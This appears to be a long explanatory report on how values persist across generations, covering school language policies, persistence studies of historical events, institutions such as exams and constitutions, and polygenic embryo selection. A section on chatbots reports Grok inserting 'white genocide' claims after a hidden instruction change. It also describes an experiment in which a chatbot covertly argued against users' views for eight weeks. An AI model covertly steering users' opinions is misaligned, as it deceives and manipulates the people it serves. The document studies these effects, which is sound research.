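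Other language laws made little difference in either direction. In 1919 alone, sixteen states made English the only language of instruction. Research described by the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics found that such laws had almost no average effect on immigrant children's English, literacy, years of schooling or army service. Literacy in English did improve among children in city centres and those whose parents could not read or did not speak English well. Most immigrant children seem to have been adopting American ways quickly already, so the laws changed little for them.

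Indonesia's government met a different kind of resistance, from Islamic schools. In the mid-1970s it built 61,000 public elementary schools, partly to build a nation and curb the influence of religion, according to *Islam and the State* (2020), an early version of a study by the economists Samuel Bazzi, Masyhur Hilmy and Benjamin Marx. The later version, *Religion, Education, and the State* (2025), describes how Islamic schools responded by opening in the same places, with money they raised through informal taxes.

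The state won the competition for young children, but this increased demand for secondary education, much of which Islamic schools supplied, so religious education grew overall. Bazzi and colleagues also found that the secular regime lost votes in the short run where it had built more schools. Islamic schools founded in this period still teach a more distinctly religious curriculum, and people exposed to the building programme as children are now more invested in religion than in national identity.

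### What families already believe

Parents can offset the influence of schools by what they teach at home. In slides from a talk, Fouka (2023) compared how the numbers of schools, teachers and Sunday-school pupils changed between 1916 and 1921 in states with and without a ban on German in schools. Fouka treats the comparison as direct evidence that parents replaced what schools had stopped teaching. The children of such parents also influence each other, so extra effort at home can grow into a backlash across a whole community.

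Bisin and Verdier's model of parental effort gives a rough rule for when this will happen. In the earlier example, where 20% of people care about animals, concerned parents directly persuade 60% of their children, and 68% end up concerned. Now suppose schools start teaching that animals don't matter, which cuts a child's chance of picking up the value elsewhere from 20% to 10%. If parents tried no harder, 64% of their children would end up concerned. But in the model they respond by trying harder and directly persuade 67.5%, so about 71% end up concerned, compared with 68% before the lessons began.

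Let x be the chance of picking up the parents' value outside the home, and ΔV how much the parents mind losing the child to the other side. The share of children who keep the value is

x + (1 − x)²ΔV.

When lessons oppose parents' values, children whose parents don't directly persuade them become less likely to pick up those values from others, so parents try harder to persuade them. A small drop in that likelihood raises the share of children who end up with their parents' values if parents already persuade more than half of them directly, and lowers it if they persuade fewer than half. In the same example, indifferent parents directly persuade only 30% of their children. Suppose schools taught concern for animals, and the chance that the remaining children picked up indifference from others fell from 80% to 70%. The share of these parents' children who stayed indifferent would fall from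 86% to 83.5%. The parents' extra effort would offset nearly two-thirds of the lessons' effect.

By this reasoning, schools can change the children of a relaxed majority more easily than those of a committed minority, which German Americans resemble. The model also applies only if parents notice what schools are doing and can oppose it. A ban on a family's language is easier to notice than a new chapter in a politics textbook. In China, the textbooks' effect did not differ significantly between students whose parents belonged to the Communist Party and those whose parents did not, so families may have done little to reinforce or resist the lessons.

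Few German families resisted Nazi schooling. Voigtländer and Voth quote Alfons Heck, once a high-ranking member of the Hitler Youth, who wrote that his generation had no chance "unless our parents were brave enough to resist the tide". Parents had less reason to resist where antisemitism was already common.

Agreement at home cannot fully explain why some policies succeed. Fouka's slides also list language policies that made populations more alike in nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia, where many families presumably spoke another language at home. The known successes and failures also differ in many other ways, including how long the policy lasted, how harshly officials enforced it and whether there was a rival school nearby. Half a dozen cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered.

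### Can a chatbot do the same?

A company that runs a popular chatbot can change what the chatbot tells millions of people by editing one hidden instruction. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok started inserting claims about a supposed white genocide in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The problem was obvious in that case, but a subtler instruction might escape notice.

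Chatbots are persuasive when people discuss politics with them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports an experiment in which conversations of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. But researchers arrange the conversations in such experiments, and most people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot.

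In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service to test persuasion in ordinary use. They recruited registered voters in three American states, gave them four weeks to get used to the service, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

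| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to discuss basic income. It brought up the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect across the whole group, 0.034 standard deviations, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people the argument reached, which is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.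 The covert remarks were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing may explain part of the contrast. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while many people in the covert group had gone days or weeks without hearing the argument. The effect of being in the covert group was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the final 24 hours, and 0.059 among those whose conversations had offered one in the final week. These people may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that the effect fades quickly.

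In a side experiment that measured fading directly, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably to some of them. Attitudes became more favourable by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that, or about 60%, remained three weeks later. If the effect kept fading at that rate, less than a thousandth of it would survive a year, though the fading may well slow down.

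Users also partly noticed the covert persuasion. Compared with the control group, they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder and trained its model specifically to persuade would risk losing more users. It would also need enough conversations on relevant topics. In the last week of September 2026, about 6% of Americans' conversations with the chatbot Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

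### The loop between users and models

Chatbots might also change a generation's views without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers a feedback loop in which a model learns opinions from users, repeats those opinions to them, and then learns from users who have become more confident as a result. Users take the model's answer as independent support for their beliefs, although it partly reflects their own earlier views.

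In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people are trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy measurements, which on average are correct. The AI combines everybody's beliefs and reports the result. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. If everyone becomes one unit more confident, the AI gains (N − 1)λ₁ units, and each person then gets back

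(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

units, without anyone having learned anything new. If this number is below 1, the echo dies away, and the measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only steadily, so the group becomes permanently sure of a false answer.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the number is 0.81, and the group finds the truth. With both weights at 0.11, it is 1.21, and the group goes wrong. Qiu and colleagues conclude that quite moderate trust is enough for a group to go wrong. If the AI gives each user the same weight however many there are, the condition is even easier to meet with millions of users. But if it averages their views, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the number is simply λ₂, and the group goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues themselves note that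 people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

The theorem also assumes that the question has a true answer and that people have honest measurements to learn from. It therefore does not apply directly to whether animals matter, because people disagree about what would count as a measurement. That is only partly reassuring, since a shared mistake may be harder to correct without measurements.

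Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion taken from an online debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising their opinions. On all four topics, their views varied at first but ended up close together near one extreme. But language models playing people may defer more than people do, and these received no new outside evidence.

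To study real users, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts about morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an older one. Among the most active 1% of users, tracked individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

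Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed at the same time, and a year is very short for a feedback loop that depends on training new models. The data also record what people typed rather than what they cared about, and someone can ask a chatbot about fewer moral subjects without changing their moral views.

### Opinions and lasting values

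Someone who learns that basic income would cost less than they thought may come to support it without caring more about poor people than before. To show that teaching has changed a value, researchers need to find the change in choices that require a sacrifice, in new situations, or long after the lessons have stopped.

| Teaching | Latest measurement | Evidence beyond answers to a survey |
|---|---|---|
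| China's politics textbooks | Up to 4 years after school | Less investment in shares and bonds |
| Nazi schooling | 61 years after the regime fell | None in these surveys, but later generations also differ |
| Life under East German communism | 27 years after reunification | None in these surveys, but children born later also differ |
| American bans on German | Adulthood | Volunteering, marriage and children's names |
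| A chatbot's case for social media | 3 weeks | None |

Parts of the Chinese result look more like changed beliefs than changed values. A student who comes to think officials seldom take bribes may dislike bribery as much as ever. Antisemitism is different because it includes hostility towards people as well as false beliefs about them. In Germany, it lasted for half a century after the government stopped teaching it.

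Chatbots have so far been better at changing people's opinions than their deeper values. In experiments by Argyle et al. (2025), AI-written arguments changed people's views on policy but had weaker and inconsistent effects on how much they respected their political opponents, which is closer to a value. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with a chatbot could make people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but could not make them more confident, which a state would need to do to instil a conviction.

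We can infer little from these results about how an AI tutor would affect the values of a child it taught for years. Registered voters used Velez and colleagues' chatbot over a period of eight weeks. Committed antisemitism in old age was most common among Germans who were between 6 and 15 when the Nazi regime fell, and the oldest of them had spent most of their childhood under it.

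## How long has past influence on values lasted?

Voigtländer and Voth found traces of Nazi schooling 61 years after the regime fell. Other economists have looked for effects of much older events, such as slave raids and the adoption of the plough, on people's values today. They call this the study of persistence. Their results suggest that some differences in values last for centuries, but critics think many of them are statistical accidents.

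### How persistence studies work

Researchers start with an event that affected some places or peoples more than others, then check whether attitudes still differ in the way they would expect. Sevilla (2023), in *Persistence*, the full version of the Forethought Foundation's review, divides this method into three steps. The first two are to find a correlation between the past event and present attitudes, and then to show that the event caused the difference, ideally with a natural experiment, an accident that changed how hard the event hit each place but could not have affected attitudes in any other way.

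The third step is to find out how the effect was passed down. Sevilla thinks the best evidence comes from children who grew up in the same country but whose parents immigrated from different countries. These children share laws and an economy, so any remaining differences between them probably came from their families, through upbringing or genes.

### Slave raids and mistrust

*The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) examines whether people trust others less if slavers heavily raided their ancestors. By the end of the slave trade, Africans had reason to fear people they knew. In the 1840s a missionary asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had been enslaved. Just over 40% had been kidnapped, and almost 20% had been sold by relatives or friends. Mistrust would have been useful in such places, and parents may have passed it on to their children.

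Nunn and Wantchekon estimated the number of people shipped as slaves from each ethnic group and combined these estimates with a 2005 survey of 17 African countries. In the survey, about 20,000 people from 185 ethnic groups said how much they trusted their relatives, neighbours, local council, and members of their own and other ethnic groups. Trust was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of exposure to the slave trade. Exposure explained only about 1% of the variation in trust in neighbours.

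The slave trade might not have caused this difference, since groups that already mistrusted each other may have sold more slaves. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore used distance from the coast as a natural experiment, and found similar results. Groups near the sea lost more people to the slave trade, and before the slave trades, Africans south of the Sahara had no overseas trade that could have affected their trust in some other way. In Asia and Europe, distance from the coast had no clear link with trust, as we would expect if the slave trade explains the link in Africa.

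People may also mistrust their neighbours because their neighbours are untrustworthy. To separate this from inherited mistrust, Nunn and Wantchekon measured both how many slaves traders took from each person's ethnic group and how many they took from the place where the person now lives. The two effects can be distinguished because people who move keep their upbringing but change their surroundings. Both numbers predicted mistrust, but the effect of ancestry was at least twice as large.

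### Ploughs, churches and city-states

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested the economist Ester Boserup's idea that ploughing gave men more power in the household because it takes upper-body strength. They found that fewer women work outside the home today where people's ancestors used the plough. They used differences in how well local soil suited crops that benefit from ploughing as a natural experiment. Voth (2020), who defends the field in the survey *Persistence*, notes that the case would be stronger if they had shown that gender roles in those places were already more unequal in the past.

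Schulz and colleagues argue that the medieval Western Church made people more individualistic by breaking up large kin groups. They compared countries by how long the Church had been present and also studied immigrants' children, but they had no natural experiment.

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2016) found that Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages have more civic spirit today. For example, their pupils cheat less in national maths exams. Sevilla could confirm only one of the paper's results, that such cities were more likely to have received a gold medal for resisting fascism. Voth suggests that geography could explain the pattern, because whatever made a city rich and independent in 1200, such as access to the coast, may still make it rich.

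The table adds a fifth study, Voigtländer and Voth (2012), which compared German towns that attacked their Jewish residents during the Black Death with towns that did not. The correlations come from Sevilla and show the difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. The last column comes from *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024), which reanalysed four of the five studies. A p-value is the chance of finding a link at least this strong if none existed.

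| Past event | Later outcome | Period | Correlation | Sevilla's rating of the correlation | p-value after Conley and Kelly's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | Trust | 1400–1900 to 2005 | −0.19 | Moderate | 0.58 |
| Plough use | Women in the workforce | 1800–1950 to 2000 | −0.32 | Weak | 0.18 |
| Western Church | Individualism and related traits | 500–1500 to 2014 | 0.49 | Strong | 0.28 (for kinship and individualism) |
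| Self-governing Italian cities | Medals for resisting fascism | 1176 to 1943–1945 | 0.37 | Moderate | Not tested |
| Black Death pogroms | Antisemitism between the wars | 1348–1350 to 1920–1945 | 0.11 | Moderate | 0.07 |

### Neighbours resemble each other

The economist Morgan Kelly has been the field's most persistent critic. Neighbouring places tend to be alike in many ways, so data from 250 towns contain much less information than 250 unrelated observations would. Conley and Kelly ran simulations in which they generated two unrelated variables across 250 imaginary towns, with realistic similarity between neighbours. A standard test found a significant link between the variables in 38% of the simulations, when it should have found one in about 5%.

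They then reanalysed one leading result from each of 30 persistence studies. They removed broad geographical trends and, in most cases, treated the map as four or five large regions. Two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level. Kelly (2020), in *Understanding Persistence*, had found that simple checks for geographical trends typically more than halved the effect.

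The correction also makes the test miss many modest but real effects, because with four regions a result has to be 3.2 standard errors from zero to count as significant, rather than about 2. Conley and Kelly accept this, and say of history's legacies that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". Their p-value of 0.58 therefore removes much of the evidence that the slave trade caused mistrust, but does not show that it didn't.

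One reply is that some analyses suffer less from the problem. Migration mixes people from different regions, so comparisons of migrants or immigrants' children depend less on who lives near whom. Voth considers this kind of evidence crucial to the case that the slave trade affected trust. Sevilla was at first troubled that the slave-trade result disappears without respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, but later decided that these respondents, who make up about a quarter of the sample, are too many to count as outliers.

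The Church result shows why the two sides can disagree about similar data. Sevilla found no sign that neighbouring countries distorted it, and rated it the strongest of the seven correlations he reviewed. But Western Europe differs from the rest of the world in many ways besides its history with the Church. Conley and Kelly tested a version that relates individualism to the strength of kinship ties. Its p-value rises from below 0.001 to 0.04 with simple controls for world region and latitude, and to 0.28 with their full corrections.

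Recent work has improved the tests but has not settled how many results are real. Conley and Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* was published in a journal in 2025. Müller and Watson, in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, showed that when places resemble their neighbours strongly enough, tests still produce false positives even with the usual corrections. The field's defenders, including Voth, now take the problem seriously too. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth 2026) presents software that detects and corrects it, with a guide for other researchers.

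Sevilla averaged the results of the studies he reviewed to predict what similar studies would find. The average effect was about 0.28 standard deviations for correlations, and 0.11 for the few analyses that tried to isolate a cause. He warns that the studies measure very different things and that later checks may overturn some of their findings. An effect of about 0.1 standard deviations is a reasonable guess, but the effect could easily be zero in any particular case.

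### Influence that reached everyone

All these studies would miss an influence that spread everywhere. Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence* defines persistence partly as an effect that explains differences between places, so by that definition a value that everybody adopts doesn't count as persisting. Suppose the medieval Church made Europeans more individualistic by 1 standard deviation, and those under its influence longest by 1.1. A comparison within Europe would find an effect of only 0.1.

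This also affects how we interpret a shrinking difference. If one village cares about animals and its neighbour doesn't, the gap closes if either the first village stops caring or the second one starts. The couple would be dismayed by the first outcome and delighted by the second, but a persistence study would record both as the same loss of influence.

### What survives twenty generations

Suppose that a tenth of a difference in values does survive for 20 generations, or roughly six hundred years. If the same share r is passed on each time, then

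r²⁰ = 0.1, so r = 0.1^(1/20) ≈ 0.89.

This is far higher than the 0.28 to 0.5 that a single family might achieve.

| Share kept each generation (r) | Left after 3 generations | Left after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, a plausible figure for one family | 6% | About one part in 100 million |
| 0.75, the figure for East and West Germans | 42% | 0.3% |
| 0.89 | 70% | 10% |

The starting assumption is shaky. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a tenth of the original effect only if the slave trade initially lowered trust by one standard deviation, and nobody knows how much it did. But over 20 generations, this uncertainty has little effect on r, which would be 0.92 if a fifth of the original effect survived and 0.86 if a twentieth did.

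The assumed size of the original effect matters more over short periods. The slave trade ended only about four generations before the 2005 survey. If it originally lowered trust by 1 standard deviation for each standard deviation of exposure, and 0.16 remained by the survey, then the share of the effect surviving each generation (r) would be only 0.63. Nunn and Wantchekon suggest that the effect may still be fading. The Black Death pogroms are better evidence of long persistence, since about 20 generations separate them from the Nazis, but a pogrom is only a rough sign of how antisemitic a town was.

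Communities can explain how r gets as high as 0.89 even though parents alone pass on much less. Suppose 40% of a child's concern for animals comes from its family, 49% from its village and the rest from the outside world. A family that differs from its village passes on at most 40% of the difference. But if the whole village differs from the outside world, the child gets the same value from family and village, and the village keeps 89% of its difference. Institutions can also help values persist. Nunn and Wantchekon describe a model in which mistrustful people vote for weak institutions, which let people cheat each other and give the next generation good reason to be mistrustful.

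Poor measurement could also explain part of the gap. Suppose people's underlying values have an r of 0.89, but 55% of the variation in their survey answers is noise. Parents' and children's answers would then correlate at 0.45 × 0.89, or 0.40, even though the values themselves fade slowly. Grandparents' and grandchildren's answers would correlate at 0.36, rather than the 0.16 we would expect if r were really 0.40. Voth notes a similar pattern in income and social status, where grandparents and grandchildren are more alike than we would expect from the resemblance between parents and children. Genes could also preserve a difference in a group whose members marry each other. Nunn and Wantchekon mention the theoretical possibility that slavers captured more of the naturally trusting people.

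### Decay may not be steady

The calculation assumes that every generation loses the same share. Sevilla considers it an open question whether old effects fade, stay constant or grow. A difference could instead have two parts: 88% that halves each generation, like something parents teach, and 12% that shrinks by only 1% each generation, like something written into a town's laws. About a tenth would remain after 20 generations, as with steady decay, but after 40 generations 8% would remain, compared with 1% under steady decay. So we can't tell from one measurement after six hundred years which pattern holds, or how much of the difference will remain after another six hundred.

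An effect can even disappear and return. Ottoman armies burned and plundered many Austrian towns on their way to Vienna in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Voth describes research by Ochsner and Roesel which found that these towns were no more right-wing than others during the twentieth century, so a study in 1990 would have found an r of zero. Then, in 2005, the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union, and it gained more support in the towns that the Ottomans had attacked. Street names and coats of arms had preserved the memory of the attacks, which the party could use three centuries later.

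### When tradition is worth keeping

Persistence may also vary because some societies have more reason to keep their traditions. Learning from ancestors saves the trouble of working things out again, but only if their advice still applies. Giuliano and Nunn (2021) therefore looked at how much the climate had varied from one generation to the next. Old customs about planting and sharing food would have kept working if the weather was much the same for grandparents and grandchildren, but families that stuck to those customs would have done worse if it kept changing.

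As this reasoning predicts, people now consider tradition more important in countries where their ancestors' climate was stable. This result held up better than most in Conley and Kelly's reanalysis, with a p-value of 0.07, but the p-value was 0.28 with their simpler controls for geography. The data cover only 72 countries and measure how much people say they care about tradition, which may differ from how much of it they keep.

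If Giuliano and Nunn are right, r should fall when life changes quickly. The couple's great-grandchildren may find their ancestors' advice less useful than a medieval farmer's great-grandchildren did. In that case, estimates of r from the past six hundred years would be too high for the next sixty.

### Confucian exams, scriptures and constitutions

None of the events in these studies was meant to set people's values centuries later. A few rulers, prophets and lawmakers did try to make their principles last, mostly through institutions and fixed texts.

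China's emperors chose officials by examining them on the Confucian classics. Voth dates the first form of this system to the Han dynasty, which began in 206 BC, and says its core elements lasted for more than two thousand years. Ambitious families had a strong reason to teach their sons the same books whether or not they believed them. Kung and colleagues found that areas where more people once passed the highest exam have better-educated residents today, despite civil war and the Communist takeover. The emperors had a great deal of influence over later generations but much less control over which values lasted. They wanted loyal officials with Confucian morals, but the habit that has lasted in these data is investing in education.

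Jesuit missionaries in South America have a similar record. They built schools for the Guaraní people before the Spanish and Portuguese crowns expelled the Jesuits in the eighteenth century. Valencia Caicedo (2019) found higher levels of education near their old missions about 250 years later, but not near missions run by the Franciscans, who put less emphasis on schooling. The comparison is useful because both orders were Catholic. However, when Conley and Kelly reanalysed the data, they found no statistically significant link between literacy and distance from a Jesuit mission (p = 0.51).

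Scriptures have preserved their wording much better than exams have preserved morals, because each generation can copy the text and check the copy. But readers still decide how to interpret the text and which parts to follow. The Hebrew Bible still contains commandments to sacrifice animals, but Jews stopped making these sacrifices after the Romans destroyed the Temple in 70 AD. Many families still follow the dietary laws in the same books, which don't require a temple. In the American dispute over slavery, both defenders and opponents quoted the Bible to support their positions.

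Looking only at the religions that survived can also lead us to overestimate how well scripture preserves values. Mani, a prophet of the third century, wrote his own holy books because he thought the followers of earlier prophets had corrupted those prophets' teachings. His religion spread from the Roman Empire to China but then died out, and even accurate copies of his books could not preserve its influence without a community that wanted to read them.

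Constitutions are enforced by courts and officials, and their own rules make them hard to change. The United States has kept the same constitution since 1789 but has amended it 27 times, once to abolish the slavery that the original protected. Temperance campaigners won an amendment banning alcohol in 1919, but their opponents got it repealed in 1933, so the strongest legal protection available preserved the ban for less than fifteen years. Germany's 1949 constitution goes further and forbids any amendment that would abandon its principle of human dignity. That rule is less than three generations old, and it would not stop Germans from adopting a new constitution or judges from interpreting the current one differently.

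All three methods copy wording more reliably than the value behind it. To use them, the couple might do best to found a school or community whose members have practical reasons to keep teaching concern for animals, and leave it a short text that is hard to misread. Most such attempts probably fail within a few generations and leave little for historians to find.

### Do values harden with age?

MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools and sets. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Schliesser (2022) argues that MacAskill's case depends on three contentious claims: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity".

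The evidence gives little support to the claim that many long-run outcomes are still possible, because rapid changes in public opinion don't show this. There is better evidence for lasting influence. Persistence studies suggest that past events changed later values, but they offer no clear case of a group achieving, centuries later, the values it had aimed for.

Confucianism seems to fit the third claim. Rival schools of thought competed in China for centuries before the Han emperors backed Confucianism, which then dominated official life for most of two thousand years. But a history of successful traditions would show this pattern even if no tradition became more durable with age. Suppose half of all new traditions have a 50% chance of dying out in any century and the other half have a 5% chance. The average risk is 27.5% at first. After five centuries, nearly all the fragile traditions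 have died out and the average risk among the survivors is about 7%, even though no individual tradition's risk has changed.

To test the claim properly, researchers would have to follow individual traditions, including those that failed, and check whether each becomes harder to change as it ages. There are good reasons to think some do. For example, an exam system creates officials who owe their careers to it, and a constitution creates courts that defend it.

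Rigid arrangements can also become easier to change again. Voth gives an example from geography rather than values, a study of towns by Michaels and Rauch. After the Roman Empire fell, France's towns survived where the Romans had put them, often in places that were poor for trade. Britain's towns collapsed, and when new ones grew up in the Middle Ages, more of them were on the coast or on navigable rivers. Similarly, the Chinese government abolished the Confucian exams in 1905 after a series of defeats by foreign powers.

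## Could genetic selection or enhancement steer descendants' values?

Exams, scriptures and constitutions influence people only while someone keeps teaching, reading or enforcing them. Genes are passed down without that effort, so the couple might hope to make their descendants more likely to care about animals by influencing their genes before birth. Companies already rank embryos by predicted height and intelligence, and the same calculations show how much embryo selection could shift a value.

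### Selection, editing and moral enhancement

A couple who want to select an embryo start with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Doctors give the woman hormones so that many eggs mature at once, then collect the eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory. A typical cycle produces three to eight viable embryos. A technician takes a few cells from each and reads their DNA.

Next, a company uses studies of adults to calculate each embryo's polygenic score. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, explains that one variant might add between 0.1 and 1 millimetre to a person's height, or twice that if the person inherits it from both parents. Useful scores therefore combine a great many variants. The company ranks the embryos, the couple choose one, and a doctor transfers it to the womb, where it may fail to implant.

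Selection is limited to the combinations of genes that a couple produce. Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA, so it could add variants that neither parent has. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first children from edited embryos, in which he had tried to change a single gene. Shifting a value would take many more edits. If each variant raised concern for animals by 0.01 standard deviations, raising it by a full standard deviation would take a hundred successful edits.

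An editor would also have to know which variants cause the concern. Porneso notes that almost all the variants in these scores lie in stretches of DNA with no known function. A variant may predict a trait only because people usually inherit it together with another variant that matters. Such a variant still helps to rank embryos, but editing it would not change the trait.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that people evolved to care about small groups, while modern technology lets them do enormous harm to strangers. They want scientists to pursue moral enhancement by looking for drugs or genetic treatments that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, alongside ordinary moral education. Children would not inherit a drug's effects, so each generation would have to decide to take it. The evidence for such drugs is also weak. Early experiments suggested that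 the hormone oxytocin makes people more trusting, but later ones often failed to find this. Some found that oxytocin made people favour their own group, which would hardly help animals.

### How much could selection change a child?

Let R² be the share of the variation in a trait that a score predicts across the population. Embryos from the same couple are siblings, so their scores have only about half the variance of strangers' scores. The expected gain over an average embryo, in standard deviations of the trait, is

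gain = Eₙ × √(R²/2),

where Eₙ is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. With ten embryos, Eₙ is 1.54. A score that predicts 5% of the variation then gives a gain of 1.54 × √0.025 = 0.24 standard deviations, and one that predicts 1% gives 0.11.

| Embryos | Eₙ | Gain if R² = 0.01 | Gain if R² = 0.05 | Gain if R² = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
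| 5 | 1.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Better scores help more than extra embryos. In *Creating Future People*, Anomaly (2024) expects laboratories to give couples far more embryos by turning ordinary cells, such as blood cells, into eggs, and calls this technology transformative. But going from ten embryos to a hundred raises the gain by only 63%, while raising a score's R² from 0.01 to 0.05 more than doubles it. Making eggs and sperm from the cells of embryos could have a larger effect, because a laboratory could then breed and select several generations before anyone was born, though nobody has done this with humans.

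If the couple chose from ten embryos with the 5% score, their child would be expected to gain 0.24 standard deviations. If their descendants had children with unselected partners and didn't select embryos themselves, a grandchild would keep 0.12 and a great-grandchild 0.06. If each generation repeated the selection, the great-grandchildren's gain would be 0.42, and later generations would approach 0.48. But the descendants would have to want the same trait, so the couple would again depend on teaching.

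The formula assumes that the couple select for only one trait, that any of the embryos could become a child, that partners are not alike in the relevant genes, and that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers. Most departures from these assumptions make the gain smaller. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) also calculated that selecting equally for T unrelated traits divides the gain in each by √T. Parents who selected for concern for animals, intelligence, height and cheerfulness would get half the gain in each that they would get by selecting for it alone.

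### Tests on simulated and real families

Karavani and colleagues simulated embryos from the DNA of real adults because they could not wait for real embryos to grow up. With ten embryos per couple, choosing the one with the highest genetic score raised predicted height by about 3 centimetres or predicted IQ by about 3 points. With five embryos, the gains were about 2.5 centimetres or 2.5 points. Their genetic score for IQ accounted for 4.3% of the variation in IQ. At that accuracy, the formula gives gains of 3.4 points with ten embryos and 2.6 with five.

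They then looked at 28 large families with grown children, and treated each family's children as if they had been embryos in a single IVF cycle. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only 7 families. In 5 families, that child was shorter than the sibling average.

The couple would face the same uncertainty. If concern for animals is 56% heritable, as assumed earlier, and the rest of the variation is unrelated to the family, a child chosen with the 5% score would have about a 61% chance of being more concerned about animals than would be expected of a child from an average embryo, compared with 50% for a child from an embryo picked at random.

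Later estimates are somewhat higher. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the gain from choosing among ten embryos at up to 6 IQ points, or about ten months of schooling, assuming the best polygenic score that current methods could produce. Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo selection, projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest scorers, the top embryo would be only about 7 points above the average, which is the more useful comparison for parents who would otherwise have picked one at random.

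### Why heritable traits can be hard to predict

Twin studies put the heritability of IQ at 60–80%, yet the scores that Karavani and colleagues used predicted only about 5% of the variation. Twin researchers compare whole people and don't need to know which variants matter. Someone building a score has to estimate thousands of tiny effects separately, and most studies miss rare variants. An approximate formula for a score's accuracy is

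R² = h² / (1 + M / (Nh²)),

where h² is the share of variation that goes with the common variants a study measures, N is the number of people in the study, and M is the effective number of separate stretches of DNA. Suppose common variants account for 10% of the variation in concern for animals, and M is 60,000. A study of 100,000 people would produce a score with an R² of about 1.4%. With a million people it would be about 6%, and with ten million about 9%. No study, however large, could push it above 10%.

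Scores also tend to be less accurate within families. Part of a score's accuracy across the population can come from predicting how people's parents behaved. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* points out that siblings have the same parents and ancestry, so this part of the score cannot help distinguish between them. A score for religiosity, for example, might mostly identify people whose parents took them to church, which would not help a couple choose between embryos that would all grow up in the same home.

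By one set of estimates, choosing the person with the highest genetic score for education from ten unrelated people yields an expected gain of 1.36 years of schooling, but choosing from ten embryos of European ancestry yields only 0.53. Siblings vary less than unrelated people, which alone would reduce the gain to 0.96 years. Most of the remaining drop comes from the score's lower accuracy within families. For embryos of African ancestry, the expected gain is just 0.23 years, because most genetic studies have used people of European descent.

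A score can also stop working when society changes. Porneso imagines building a score for educational achievement from sixteenth-century women, few of whom could get an education, and says it would predict nothing about achievement today. A score for concern about animals might have the same problem. In a society where only unusually sensitive people avoid meat, the score might pick out sensitivity. Sixty years later, when vegetarian food might be cheap and fashionable, it might pick out only people who like to fit in.

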